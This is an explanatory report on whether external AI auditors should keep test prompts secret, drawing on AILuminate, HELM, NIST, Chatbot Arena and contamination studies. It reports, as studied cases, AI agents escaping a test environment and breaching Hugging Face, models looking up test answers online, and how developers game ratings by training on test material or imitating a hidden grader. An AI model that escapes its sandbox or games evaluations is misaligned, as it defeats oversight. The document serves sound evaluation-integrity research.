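# Should external AI auditors withhold their test prompts from the companies they rate?

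## What does it mean to withhold a test prompt?

In an external audit of an AI system, an organization outside the company that built the system tests it and publishes or reports a judgement. The auditor usually writes a set of prompts (inputs of the kind a user might type), sends them to the system and grades the responses. An auditor that gives the system an overall grade or rank is also a rater. People who buy, regulate or use AI systems rely on these judgements because they have few other ways to check what the companies tell them.

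If an auditor lets a company see its test prompts, the company can tune its system to them, and a good grade may then be poor evidence of how the system handles other inputs. Withholding the prompts prevents that tuning, but it also makes it hard for the company or the public to check the grade, and for the company to fix the faults behind it.

Some writers use the word "audit" more narrowly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve it for rigorous outside scrutiny with deep, secure access to a company's non-public information, and they thought no such audits yet existed for the most advanced systems. A broader sense, which includes a charity with a list of questions, suits this report better because anyone who grades responses has prompts they could disclose or withhold.

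### Who tests, and with what access

Anyone can open a chatbot's public app and start typing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places outside researchers and civil society groups in this "black-box" position, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built queries from false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Government auditors also do this kind of testing. *Artificial Intelligence*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports covert testing on common AI platforms,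 in which the tested party does not know that the customer is a tester.

The developer interface, or API, is a connection through which software can send thousands of prompts and collect the responses, which makes large tests easy to run. But an auditor who uses it may not be testing what the public uses, since a company may add instructions and filters to the model in its own app. Brundage and colleagues also note that providers update models in the middle of a test, or switch to weaker versions when their servers are overloaded, without telling anybody.

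A company may also give chosen evaluators special access, such as a model before release, a version with fewer safeguards, or a view of its internal workings. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms of collaboration: independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts. Small specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do government bodies in Britain and the United States. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

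This kind of testing depends on companies volunteering for it, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted, and a company's terms can be strict. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were settled in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

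More access to a model does not always improve an audit's measurements. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating how differently it treated two groups. Access to internals was decisive, however, in catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Still, they give some reason to think that a rater with only prompts can measure average behaviour reasonably well but remains vulnerable to a company that cheats.

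An auditor's type of access also limits what it can keep secret. An auditor with an ordinary account can hide that it is running a test. One that works at the company's offices or has a dedicated connection to its servers can't hide this, so its prompts may be the only thing it can still keep secret.

### From a thousand responses to a grade

Suppose an auditor has written 1,000 prompts to find out how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of self-harm. In 100 of them the danger is urgent. The auditor sends each prompt once to each of three chatbots, which can go by the names Alder, Birch and Cedar, and so collects 3,000 responses. A grader, human or automated, compares each response with written rules and marks it as a pass or a fail. A formula then turns the marks into a score. (The auditor, the chatbots and the figures are invented.)

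| Chatbot | Urgent prompts passed (of 100) | Other prompts passed (of 900) | Score if every prompt counts equally | Score if urgent prompts count for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 880 | 94% | 79% |
| Birch | 95 | 805 | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar | 70 | 710 | 78% | 74% |

Alder ranks first under one formula and Birch under the other, even though both formulas score the same responses. The final ranking therefore depends on both the chatbots and the auditor's opinions, and a reader who sees only the ranking can't separate the two.

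Chance also affects the score. If the 1,000 prompts are a simple random sample from a much larger pool, the usual 95% margin around Birch's 90% is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or roughly two percentage points either way. If the auditor picked the prompts because earlier chatbots had failed on them, that margin doesn't measure the uncertainty about how Birch handles typical conversations of this kind. Readers need to know how the auditor chose the prompts to interpret the score, and they can learn that without reading the prompts.

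Truong, Wang and colleagues base their argument in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* on a similar distinction, between test content and test design. (A benchmark is a reusable test with a fixed way of scoring.) They count the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether a response matches a key, and the formula that combines the marks into one number as test content. Test design includes the quality the auditor sets out to measure, the evidence that scores reflect it, and the method of sampling prompts. For the self-harm test, a design document might define the users and risks in scope, explain the choice of 100 urgent cases, and report how often clinicians agreed with the grader.

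Truong and colleagues want to keep test content private but make test design public. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps the questions in current use secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

The boundary between design and content is less clear than the SAT suggests. Truong and colleagues count the scoring formula as content, because a developer can optimise for a known formula just as it can for known questions. Yet when they argue for open design, they say scoring criteria should be published. The invented table shows why this is hard to settle. If the auditor hides the weights, Alder's maker cannot see that Alder lost first place because of urgent cases. If the auditor publishes them, Alder's maker will probably work hardest on urgent cases, which most people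 would welcome. Publishing a formula does harm mainly when the formula poorly measures what people care about.

### What, from whom and when

"The auditor withheld the prompts" doesn't specify exactly what was withheld, from whom, or when. An auditor can withhold any combination of the prompts, the answer keys, the grader's instructions, the responses, and the list of failures. It can withhold them from the company, the public, or a second auditor who might check the work, and it can do so before the test, during it, or after the results are out. Here are some of the combinations for the self-harm test.

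| What the auditor holds back | From whom | Until when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | No delay | Anyone can rerun the test, and any company can train on it |
| Prompts and keys | Company and public | Publication of the results | The companies come unprepared, but the next round needs new prompts |
| Prompts and keys | Company and public | Retirement of the whole set | Scores stay comparable from year to year, and outsiders take them on trust |
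| Prompts and keys | Company and public, though a second auditor sees everything | Retirement of the whole set | One other body can look for mistakes |
| Prompts that the chatbot passed | Company | Retirement of the whole set | The company can study its failures, which no longer make a fair test |
| All prompts | Public only | Indefinitely | The company can work on every fault, or on the score alone |

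Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix to its results, so it did not withhold them permanently. Staged disclosure means releasing test material after a period of secrecy.

The company and the public are harder to separate than the table implies, because the company can read whatever the public can. An auditor who wants to hide prompts from a company therefore has to hide them from nearly everyone. But an auditor can show prompts to a company under a confidentiality agreement and still keep them from the public. It may have good reason to do this with prompts about self-harm, because some of the material could hurt a vulnerable reader.

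An auditor cannot fully withhold its prompts during a test of a chatbot on a company's servers, because it must send the company the full text of each one. Truong and colleagues point out that each such call gives the provider a chance to log the prompt and, deliberately or not, use it in later training. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they will not train on evaluation data. The auditor in the example therefore keeps its 1,000 prompts secret only until it sends them. After that, it depends on the company's restraint or on the company's failure to distinguish the prompts from real users' messages. The auditor still holds the answer keys, the grader's instructions and the marks.

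A test is contaminated when its material reaches a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. A hidden set, meaning prompts that the auditor keeps from the company and the public while they are in use, therefore loses value over time. Truong and colleagues accept this and say that private content must be maintained by rotating the sets, writing new items, or limiting how often any model is exposed to the old ones.

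### Three things to want from a rating

A rating should be hard to game. Gaming means raising a score without an equal improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Suppose Cedar's maker obtains the 1,000 prompts and trains on them, and Cedar's score rises from 78% to 99%. If Cedar then passes only 80% of 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, its score has risen by 21 points but its conduct has improved by only about two. Contamination is one way to game a rating, but a company can also do so without seeing any prompts, for example by entering many versions of a model and publicising only the best. How often companies game ratings is an empirical question. The aim of making ratings hard to game requires the auditor to keep the prompts secret from the company before the test, and afterwards for as long as the auditor means to reuse them.

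A rater can withhold its test prompts and still disclose how the test is designed. If a company learns that the rater will test responses to self-harm, and how the rater defines a good response, it can prepare only by getting better at responding to self-harm. This protection weakens as the rater discloses more detail, since a design document that lists every scenario more or less reveals the prompts.

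People also want to be able to check a rating. Suppose the grader wrongly failed 50 of Cedar's 220 failing responses. Cedar deserved 83%, and its maker has a legitimate complaint but can't prove it from the score alone. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and they cite reliance on proprietary prompts as one reason outsiders struggle to reproduce AI evaluations. An auditor can also publish some facts about an audit without putting its prompts at risk. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask for the auditors' identity, the scope of the evaluation, its method, the access and resources available, the integrity of the process (who chose and paid the auditors, for instance), and any independent review. Readers can use these facts to judge whether the auditor deserves trust, but not to find the 50 wrong marks. Finding those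 requires someone to compare the prompts, responses and grading rules, which can happen after the test and can be done by someone other than the company.

Advocates of full openness would not be satisfied with that. In Truong and colleagues' account, they argue that any hidden component can conceal bias and favours those with privileged access, and that the answer to contamination is to keep adding new test items. At the other extreme, some people regard reproducibility as secondary because a test that a model has memorised is not worth reproducing. The two camps differ partly over the resources needed to write good prompts. Openness would have few drawbacks if good prompts were free and instant to write, but clinician-reviewed prompts about self-harm take time and money to produce.

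Finally, a rating should help the company fix what is wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed. A company that wants to act on a score of 78% needs to know where Cedar failed, and the most direct way to tell it is to hand over the 220 failures. The company might then patch Cedar, which fixes only the prompts it was shown, or repair it, which also fixes unseen prompts of the same kind. Either way, Cedar now passes all 220 and, if nothing else has changed, scores 100% on the original test, so that test can't distinguish a patch from a repair. On 1,000 new prompts, a patched Cedar might still pass 78%, while a repaired one might pass 95%. A patch therefore inflates the score on the original test just as gaming does, even if the engineers acted in good faith.

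Much of the apparent conflict between these aims goes away once we ask separately whom the prompts are withheld from and when. A second auditor can still check the marks later if the prompts were secret before the test, and a company can receive its failures without the public seeing them. The remaining difficulty is reuse. Once an auditor gives Cedar's maker the 220 failures, it can no longer use them to find out whether the repair worked. Keeping them would let the auditor run the same test next year, but the chatbot may still have the same faults.

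One compromise is for the auditor to pick some prompts at random from the start and share them with the company as a practice set, keeping the rest hidden. If the auditor shared 300 of its 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on Cedar's score would widen only slightly, from about 2.6 points to 3.1. It is less clear whether Cedar's maker could learn enough from the 300 prompts about the faults that the other 700 expose.

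## What do AI raters disclose today?

Some AI raters publish every test prompt, while others publish little more than a ranking. The nonprofit MLCommons, which runs one of the largest chatbot safety tests, gives companies a practice set of prompts and keeps a second set hidden.

### Raters that publish their prompts

HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, is among the most open. According to Truong and colleagues, its makers publish all the prompts, model outputs and scoring, and document each scenario and metric in detail. A company that disagrees with its score can look up the responses that lowered it and dispute them publicly, so it hardly needs a preview or a formal right of reply. The company can also train on the prompts, which is why Truong and colleagues consider HELM susceptible to contamination.

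The British charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day and published the questions with its results. The companies had no published list to prepare from during the test, though they could in principle have noticed the repeated questions in their logs. If Full Fact reused those questions now, companies could prepare for them, as they can for HELM's.

Chatbot Arena gets its prompts from visitors, who type whatever they like and vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Truong and colleagues note that the scoring function is fixed and public. The operators can't leak future prompts because nobody has written them yet. But they also have little control over the subject matter, so a rater that wants to test how models respond to self-harm might wait a long time for enough suitable prompts.

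### AILuminate's practice and hidden sets

MLCommons' test, AILuminate, grades chatbots on how rarely they give harmful responses in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, and medical or financial advice without a disclaimer. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons bought prompts from three main suppliers and drew two sets at random from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons now has two such sets for each language it covers. Companies can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it for official grades.

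Ghosh and colleagues explain that only a tenth of MLCommons' practice prompts are free for anyone to download, though MLCommons often calls the whole set public. Developers have to request the rest. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists several ways they can then use the prompts.

| AILuminate test | Prompts | Grader | Can the company see the verdict on each prompt? | Can the company publish the result? |
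|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | Yes | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open source | Yes | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private grader | Yes | No |
| Official | 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private grader | No | Yes |

The same page describes the online practice test as a random subset of about 50% of the full prompt set. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, states that the practice and official sets have no prompts in common, so companies don't get to rehearse half of the official test. The 50% is evidently 12,000 of the 24,000 prompts in the two sets combined. MLCommons' technical page calls the 1,200-prompt demo a sample of the official test, but the FAQ and Ghosh and colleagues both place those prompts in the practice set, so the technical page is probably wrong.

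The online practice test gives companies a look at how the private grader behaves. The grader is a group of AI models that judge responses jointly. MLCommons won't reveal which models it uses, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer with a copy of the grader could build it into a chatbot as a filter, and the chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. A company that runs the online practice test sees the grader's verdicts on thousands of its chatbot's responses and could use them to train an imitation. The imitation's quality would depend partly on how many runs MLCommons allows.

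MLCommons asks companies not to train on the practice prompts, because a chatbot that has learned them will do better on the practice test than on the hidden one. Otherwise, it should score about the same on both, because the two sets are similar. If a chatbot gave harmful responses to 1% of such prompts, and each set were a simple random sample, its rates on the two sets would differ by more than a quarter of a percentage point only about one time in twenty. A rate of 1% in practice and 2% in the official test would therefore suggest that the company had trained on the practice set, or that something had gone wrong in one of the runs. Many of the prompts may be variants of one another, which would make larger differences more likely by chance. In a single category, with 1,000 prompts in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of nearly one percentage point.

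The ban on publishing practice results makes sense for the same reason. Without it, a company could train on the practice prompts and then advertise its score. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let companies circulate these results internally if they label them as unofficial.

Companies also get some warning before an official test. AIwire (2024) reported that at the launch in December 2024, none of the tested models' makers knew the prompts in advance or had access to the grader. MLCommons later announced a policy of giving developers a practice test and notifying them that it will test their systems. This gives a company time to improve its chatbot and to tune it to the practice prompts.

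### What a company learns from its AILuminate grade

After the official test, the company receives a report with an overall grade and a grade for each category, but no log of the prompts its chatbot failed. The grading formula is public, though. MLCommons compares each chatbot's rate of harmful responses with that of a reference system, which it bases on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights.

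If the reference system failed 120 of the 12,000 prompts, a chatbot with 60 failures or fewer would get "Very Good", one with 61 to 179 "Good", one with 180 to 359 "Fair", and one with more "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference system and requires no more than 12 failures. Truong and colleagues would rather keep such formulas private, but publishing this one seems to carry little risk, because a chatbot can only get a better grade by failing fewer prompts. The grader would be more tempting to game, and MLCommons keeps it secret.

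Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the grader to let few harmful responses through, so it wrongly fails many harmless ones. The plausible range for a chatbot's score can span more than one grade. Grading a chatbot against a reference system helps, because the grader is equally strict with both.

MLCommons argues in its FAQ that the large number of prompts limits the effect of individual grading mistakes. That is reasonable if the mistakes fall evenly across chatbots, but if the grader consistently misreads one company's style of refusal, adding more prompts won't fix the error. That company might find the pattern in the online practice test, where it can see individual verdicts. For the official test, MLCommons invites companies in the FAQ to email questions about a score, but doesn't promise there that they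 can reply before publication.

MLCommons backs up its secrecy with penalties. Companies may not tune a chatbot to refuse whole topics just because they appear in the test, and they may not advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. Ghosh and colleagues describe reserve prompts that MLCommons can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

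A company can still log the hidden prompts when they arrive at its servers, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the ways the test could fail. MLCommons, Google DeepMind and others are trying to prevent this by using protected hardware, in a trial that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August.

MLCommons withholds the names of the models in its report on a newer test, the draft AILuminate jailbreak test, which measures how chatbots respond to prompts that try to get around their safeguards. It does the same for other tests still in development, and it limits this draft mainly to models with openly available weights. Withholding the names protects companies from bad headlines based on an unfinished test, but it also prevents buyers from using the results to choose a chatbot, which they would probably like to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models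 earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the ordinary AILuminate test, but every model did worse against jailbreak attempts.

### Raters that hide all their test material

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software for many years. Its tests use photographs rather than prompts, but a vendor that had the photographs could similarly tune its software to them. Truong and colleagues report that NIST withholds the data from vendors during the test and often afterward. NIST tests every vendor on the same data in the same environment and publishes detailed reports and leaderboards. A vendor can therefore see how its software compares with competitors', but it can't inspect the photographs behind its errors.

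NIST offers something similar for newer kinds of AI through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Developers volunteer their models for tests on blind (previously unseen) data in a sequestered environment. Testers who run a model themselves have a big advantage over those who use a chatbot on a company's servers, because they don't have to send the company their prompts.

Scale AI, a private company, is more secretive. Its SEAL leaderboards rank models in areas such as coding and mathematics. The public can see these broad categories, but Truong and colleagues found that Scale doesn't disclose the datasets or scoring thresholds. It updates the leaderboards irregularly and plans to add external review. A rated company that suspects a mistake has little public material to support its case.

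Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale as only moderate. Both hide their data, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. NIST publishes more about its methods and is a neutral government body, whereas Scale is a business with possible conflicts of interest.

Private raters can publish rules about who gets special treatment without exposing their prompts. ARC Prize, which tests AI models and takes money from sponsors, promises that no sponsor will see unpublished test data or the design of future tests. It also refuses to edit, delay or withhold results at a sponsor's request. It publishes results on a standard schedule, after it finishes testing or after the model's public release.

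Signal65, a firm that tests how well AI systems do business tasks, sets out in advance who sees a result before publication, what they can do about it and how the firm handles mistakes. It applies the same rules to every result. A company that learns about a bad score a week early can prepare its response and perhaps lobby the rater to soften the report. Fixed rules make it easier for a competitor to notice if one company gets a longer preview.

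### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, can test some models before public release. Developers have fixed problems that these testers found, so the testers evidently share at least some of their findings with companies. A tester can describe a fault without sharing the prompts that exposed it.

In the British institute's early days, companies complained that they were told too little about its tests. They had some reason to complain, because a company that hears only that its model did badly can't easily decide whether to delay a release or tell whether the testers used a realistic setup. But a company that asks for more information might want the schedule, a description of the risks being tested, its model's failures or the prompts themselves. Of these, only disclosing the failures or the prompts would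 put the test at much risk.

The terms of agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues found that these evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that sometimes the evaluator's identity is also secret. But OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluators, recommends baseline terms.

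Governments have also begun to write shared guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* notes that keeping questions, answers or both private reduces the risk of contamination, but it doesn't require secrecy. The network expects most evaluators to start by surveying public tests, some of which will suit their purpose.

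The network also wants evaluators to hide part of the test from themselves. Evaluators often have to adjust their instructions and settings to get a model's best performance, but if they keep adjusting until the score goes up, the score will overstate the model's ability. The network therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items for these adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the final scoring. Auditors hide prompts from companies for the same reason, but here the score can be inflated without anyone having bad intentions.

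Evaluators should also keep full logs of the prompts, the responses and the automated grader's judgements, along with the model version and settings, so that a second auditor could check the grades. This guidance doesn't settle whether a company should be able to read the log of its own model's failures.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) advises evaluators to tell their audience the purpose of a test and whether it represents an ordinary user, an expert or someone with malicious aims.

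### What the rules require

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models without relying on companies to volunteer, restrict the models' access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to test models does not determine what the Commission discloses, so it could share its test prompts with companies or withhold them.

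The EU also has a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter sets out what companies that sign the code should do about the gravest risks, and one of its appendices covers outside evaluation. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its models unless it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it can't find a qualified evaluator.

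The international network's guidance adds that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, which roughly means that the test is sound and that its results hold outside the test. A test with hidden prompts can still be reproducible if a second evaluator can get the prompts and repeat the test under the same confidentiality terms.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

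Keeping the framework's rules secret goes well beyond withholding test prompts. A government can hide its test data and still publish its protocols and results, as NIST does in its face-recognition tests. When the rules are secret too, outsiders can't judge whether the government is testing for the right things, or whether it tells some companies more than others.

### Asking companies not to look

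Brundage and colleagues make some of the most detailed recommendations on handling test prompts. They want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an audit's inputs and outputs unless the auditor explicitly agrees. The promise not to view them matters because engineers who read the prompts could write similar training examples without training on the prompts themselves.

An auditor that has to send prompts to a company's servers would have trouble withholding them from the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test, but this can't reveal whether an employee read the prompts. For more sensitive audits, they recommend secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the test, and they cite comparable practices in food safety, medical devices and car emissions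 testing.

Brundage and colleagues also want companies to be able to correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed, and respond to the preliminary conclusions before the auditor finishes its report. The auditor should document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see the company's objections and how the auditor handled them. If the two sides still disagree, they could go to arbitration. The company's board and relevant executives would get the full report, and the public could get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

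These two recommendations partly conflict. A company that hasn't seen the prompts can correct a model's name or a test date, but it can't prove that a mark is wrong. The consent requirement can resolve this, because the auditor can agree to release the disputed items and stop using them.

AILuminate might be large enough to allow this. A chatbot that failed 1% of the official prompts would have 120 failures, so MLCommons could show its maker every one and still have 99% of the set left. But if it did this for ten such companies whose chatbots failed on entirely different prompts, it would reveal 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the set. These would also be the hardest prompts, and unless MLCommons replaced them with equally hard ones, the next round of chatbots would get better grades without being any safer.

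## Do scores rise when companies have seen the test?

A company can game a rating in at least three ways. It can train its AI system on the test prompts, train it for the kind of test the rater uses, or submit many versions and publish the best result. Hiding the prompts prevents the first but does much less to prevent the other two. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding, so it is less informative about safety ratings.

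### Training on the test prompts

The cleanest way to measure the effect of contamination is to add a test to a model's training data deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test in the training data. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, and a model has to write out each solution.

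Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But scores fell to roughly zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models hadn't learned any mathematics.

These experiments used large doses of test data. The biggest model trained on about 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies of the test made up around 2% of its data. Leading models train on thousands of times more text, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text weakens the effect.

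A company that wanted to cheat could do it more cheaply in a later stage of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gave a mid-sized model about 14,000 extra training examples, including three copies of each of six tests. The model averaged 53% on those tests, while one given 15,000 clean examples, with no test questions among them, averaged 42%. But training on 1.2 million clean examples produced an average of 61%, so a company that could afford that much training would have done better without cheating.

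Schaeffer and colleagues' small models could barely solve MATH problems they had not seen, so nearly all their success came from memory. A strong model has less to gain from having seen the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. People could barely tell the new problems from the old and found them about equally hard. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had learned enough arithmetic that it didn't matter whether they had seen the old problems.

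*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of memorised text in 31 open models. About half seemed to have trained on the practice problems that come with two mathematics tests, which is usually allowed. There was weaker evidence that models had seen the actual test problems. One small model could complete every sampled passage in 67 practice problems and 25 test problems from MATH, one of the two tests.

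More recent leaks are harder to explain away. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, and even reproduced a typo. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test. A comparable DeepSeek model recited 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA ones.

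*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted every question that a model recited as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's average across 20 tests from 85% to 69% and moved it from first of the four models to last. This almost certainly exaggerates how much the leak raised ERNIE's scores, because a model may be able to solve a question that it can also recite. The published figures allow a rough check. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80% of the questions and got about 86% of the others right, compared with 91% overall. On OpenBookQA, it got about 97% of the others right, compared with 99% overall. Unless ERNIE had also memorised questions that it didn't recite, the leak added only a few points on these two tests.

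Grading rules can leak too. When asked to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro included four vocal ranges that the grader checks but the instructions never mention. A model could perhaps guess these from music textbooks. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the grader's unstated rules, and the model kept following the old rule. That result, from an audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeated, is harder to explain as a guess.

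A model that can search the web during a test can benefit from public answers even if it never trained on them. NIST notes that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many tests, scores fell by about 15%. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, found much less of this in its own logs. On one cybersecurity test, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had looked up the answer.

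### Training for the kind of test

Suppose the auditor in the self-harm example keeps all 1,000 prompts secret but states in its design document, as it should, that each is a single message in English. Cedar's maker can write 50,000 messages like that and train Cedar on them. Cedar will probably do better on the hidden prompts, and users who send such messages will benefit. But Cedar may do no better with a user who writes in Spanish or who hints at self-harm over a long conversation.

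In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that this problem would remain even if no prompt leaked, because a company that knows which tasks count has a reason to neglect the rest. They suggest that raters draw tasks at random, so that companies can't be sure what to prepare for. A rater that publishes results regularly would still gradually reveal its usual mix of tasks, so it would have to keep adding new kinds of task. This complicates the case for publishing test designs, since companies could use a detailed design to see what they can safely ignore.

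Chatbot Arena shows how much a company might gain from training on data from a test, even though nobody can see the Arena's prompts in advance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a rival model on 500 Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the copy that got 70% of its training data from the Arena won 49.9%. The 70% copy did slightly worse than the copy with no Arena data on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

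Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. That's plausible, but MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the second copy might really have improved at it. Some of the gain could also come from repeated prompts, since 7% of the Arena prompts they collected in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Companies don't have equal access to this training data, because those whose models appear in more Arena contests collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

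Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal that a model was trained narrowly for them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* retested two models on 89 coding tasks after another team had changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Narrow training could explain the drops, but the new versions may simply be harder. Testing a model known not to have trained for the original tasks would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

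### Publishing the best of many versions

A company can benefit from luck without knowing anything about the prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The researchers couldn't see those versions' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

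To estimate the effect of luck alone, suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and each score equals the true level plus random noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the true level. The best of 27 independent scores is below that point only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(z)²⁷. This equals one half when z is about 1.95, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations above the true level. On average, it is about 2.0 standard deviations above.

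An experiment by Singh and colleagues helps estimate how many points that is. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries, so 20 points could move a model several places.

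Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly ordinary product development. If the versions' true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner would score about 30 points above the average version. Roughly half of that lead would come from real quality and half from luck. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gains, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

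Luck affects scores less on a longer test. If a chatbot's true pass rate on the self-harm test is 90%, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would score about 92% on 1,000 prompts, assuming their mistakes are independent. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, choosing the luckiest of 27 versions could make a true failure rate of 1% look like about 0.8%.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. With three equally good versions, the expected gain from luck falls from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85. A rater could also remove this kind of luck by retesting the chosen version on fresh prompts and publishing only that result.

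### Comparing the same models on public and hidden tests

If companies often trained on public tests, their models should do worse on hidden tests of the same kind. *GIM* (2026) found no sign of this. It scored 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a reasoning test, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97. No model did noticeably better on the public half. But the test was new, so companies probably had little time to train on it.

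*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on recently reported software bugs and found that they did far worse than on SWE-bench, an older public test of the same skill. The best combination of agent and model fixed 23% of the new bugs in projects that SWE-bench had used, but only 19% in other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with a project may help a model even when the bug is new.

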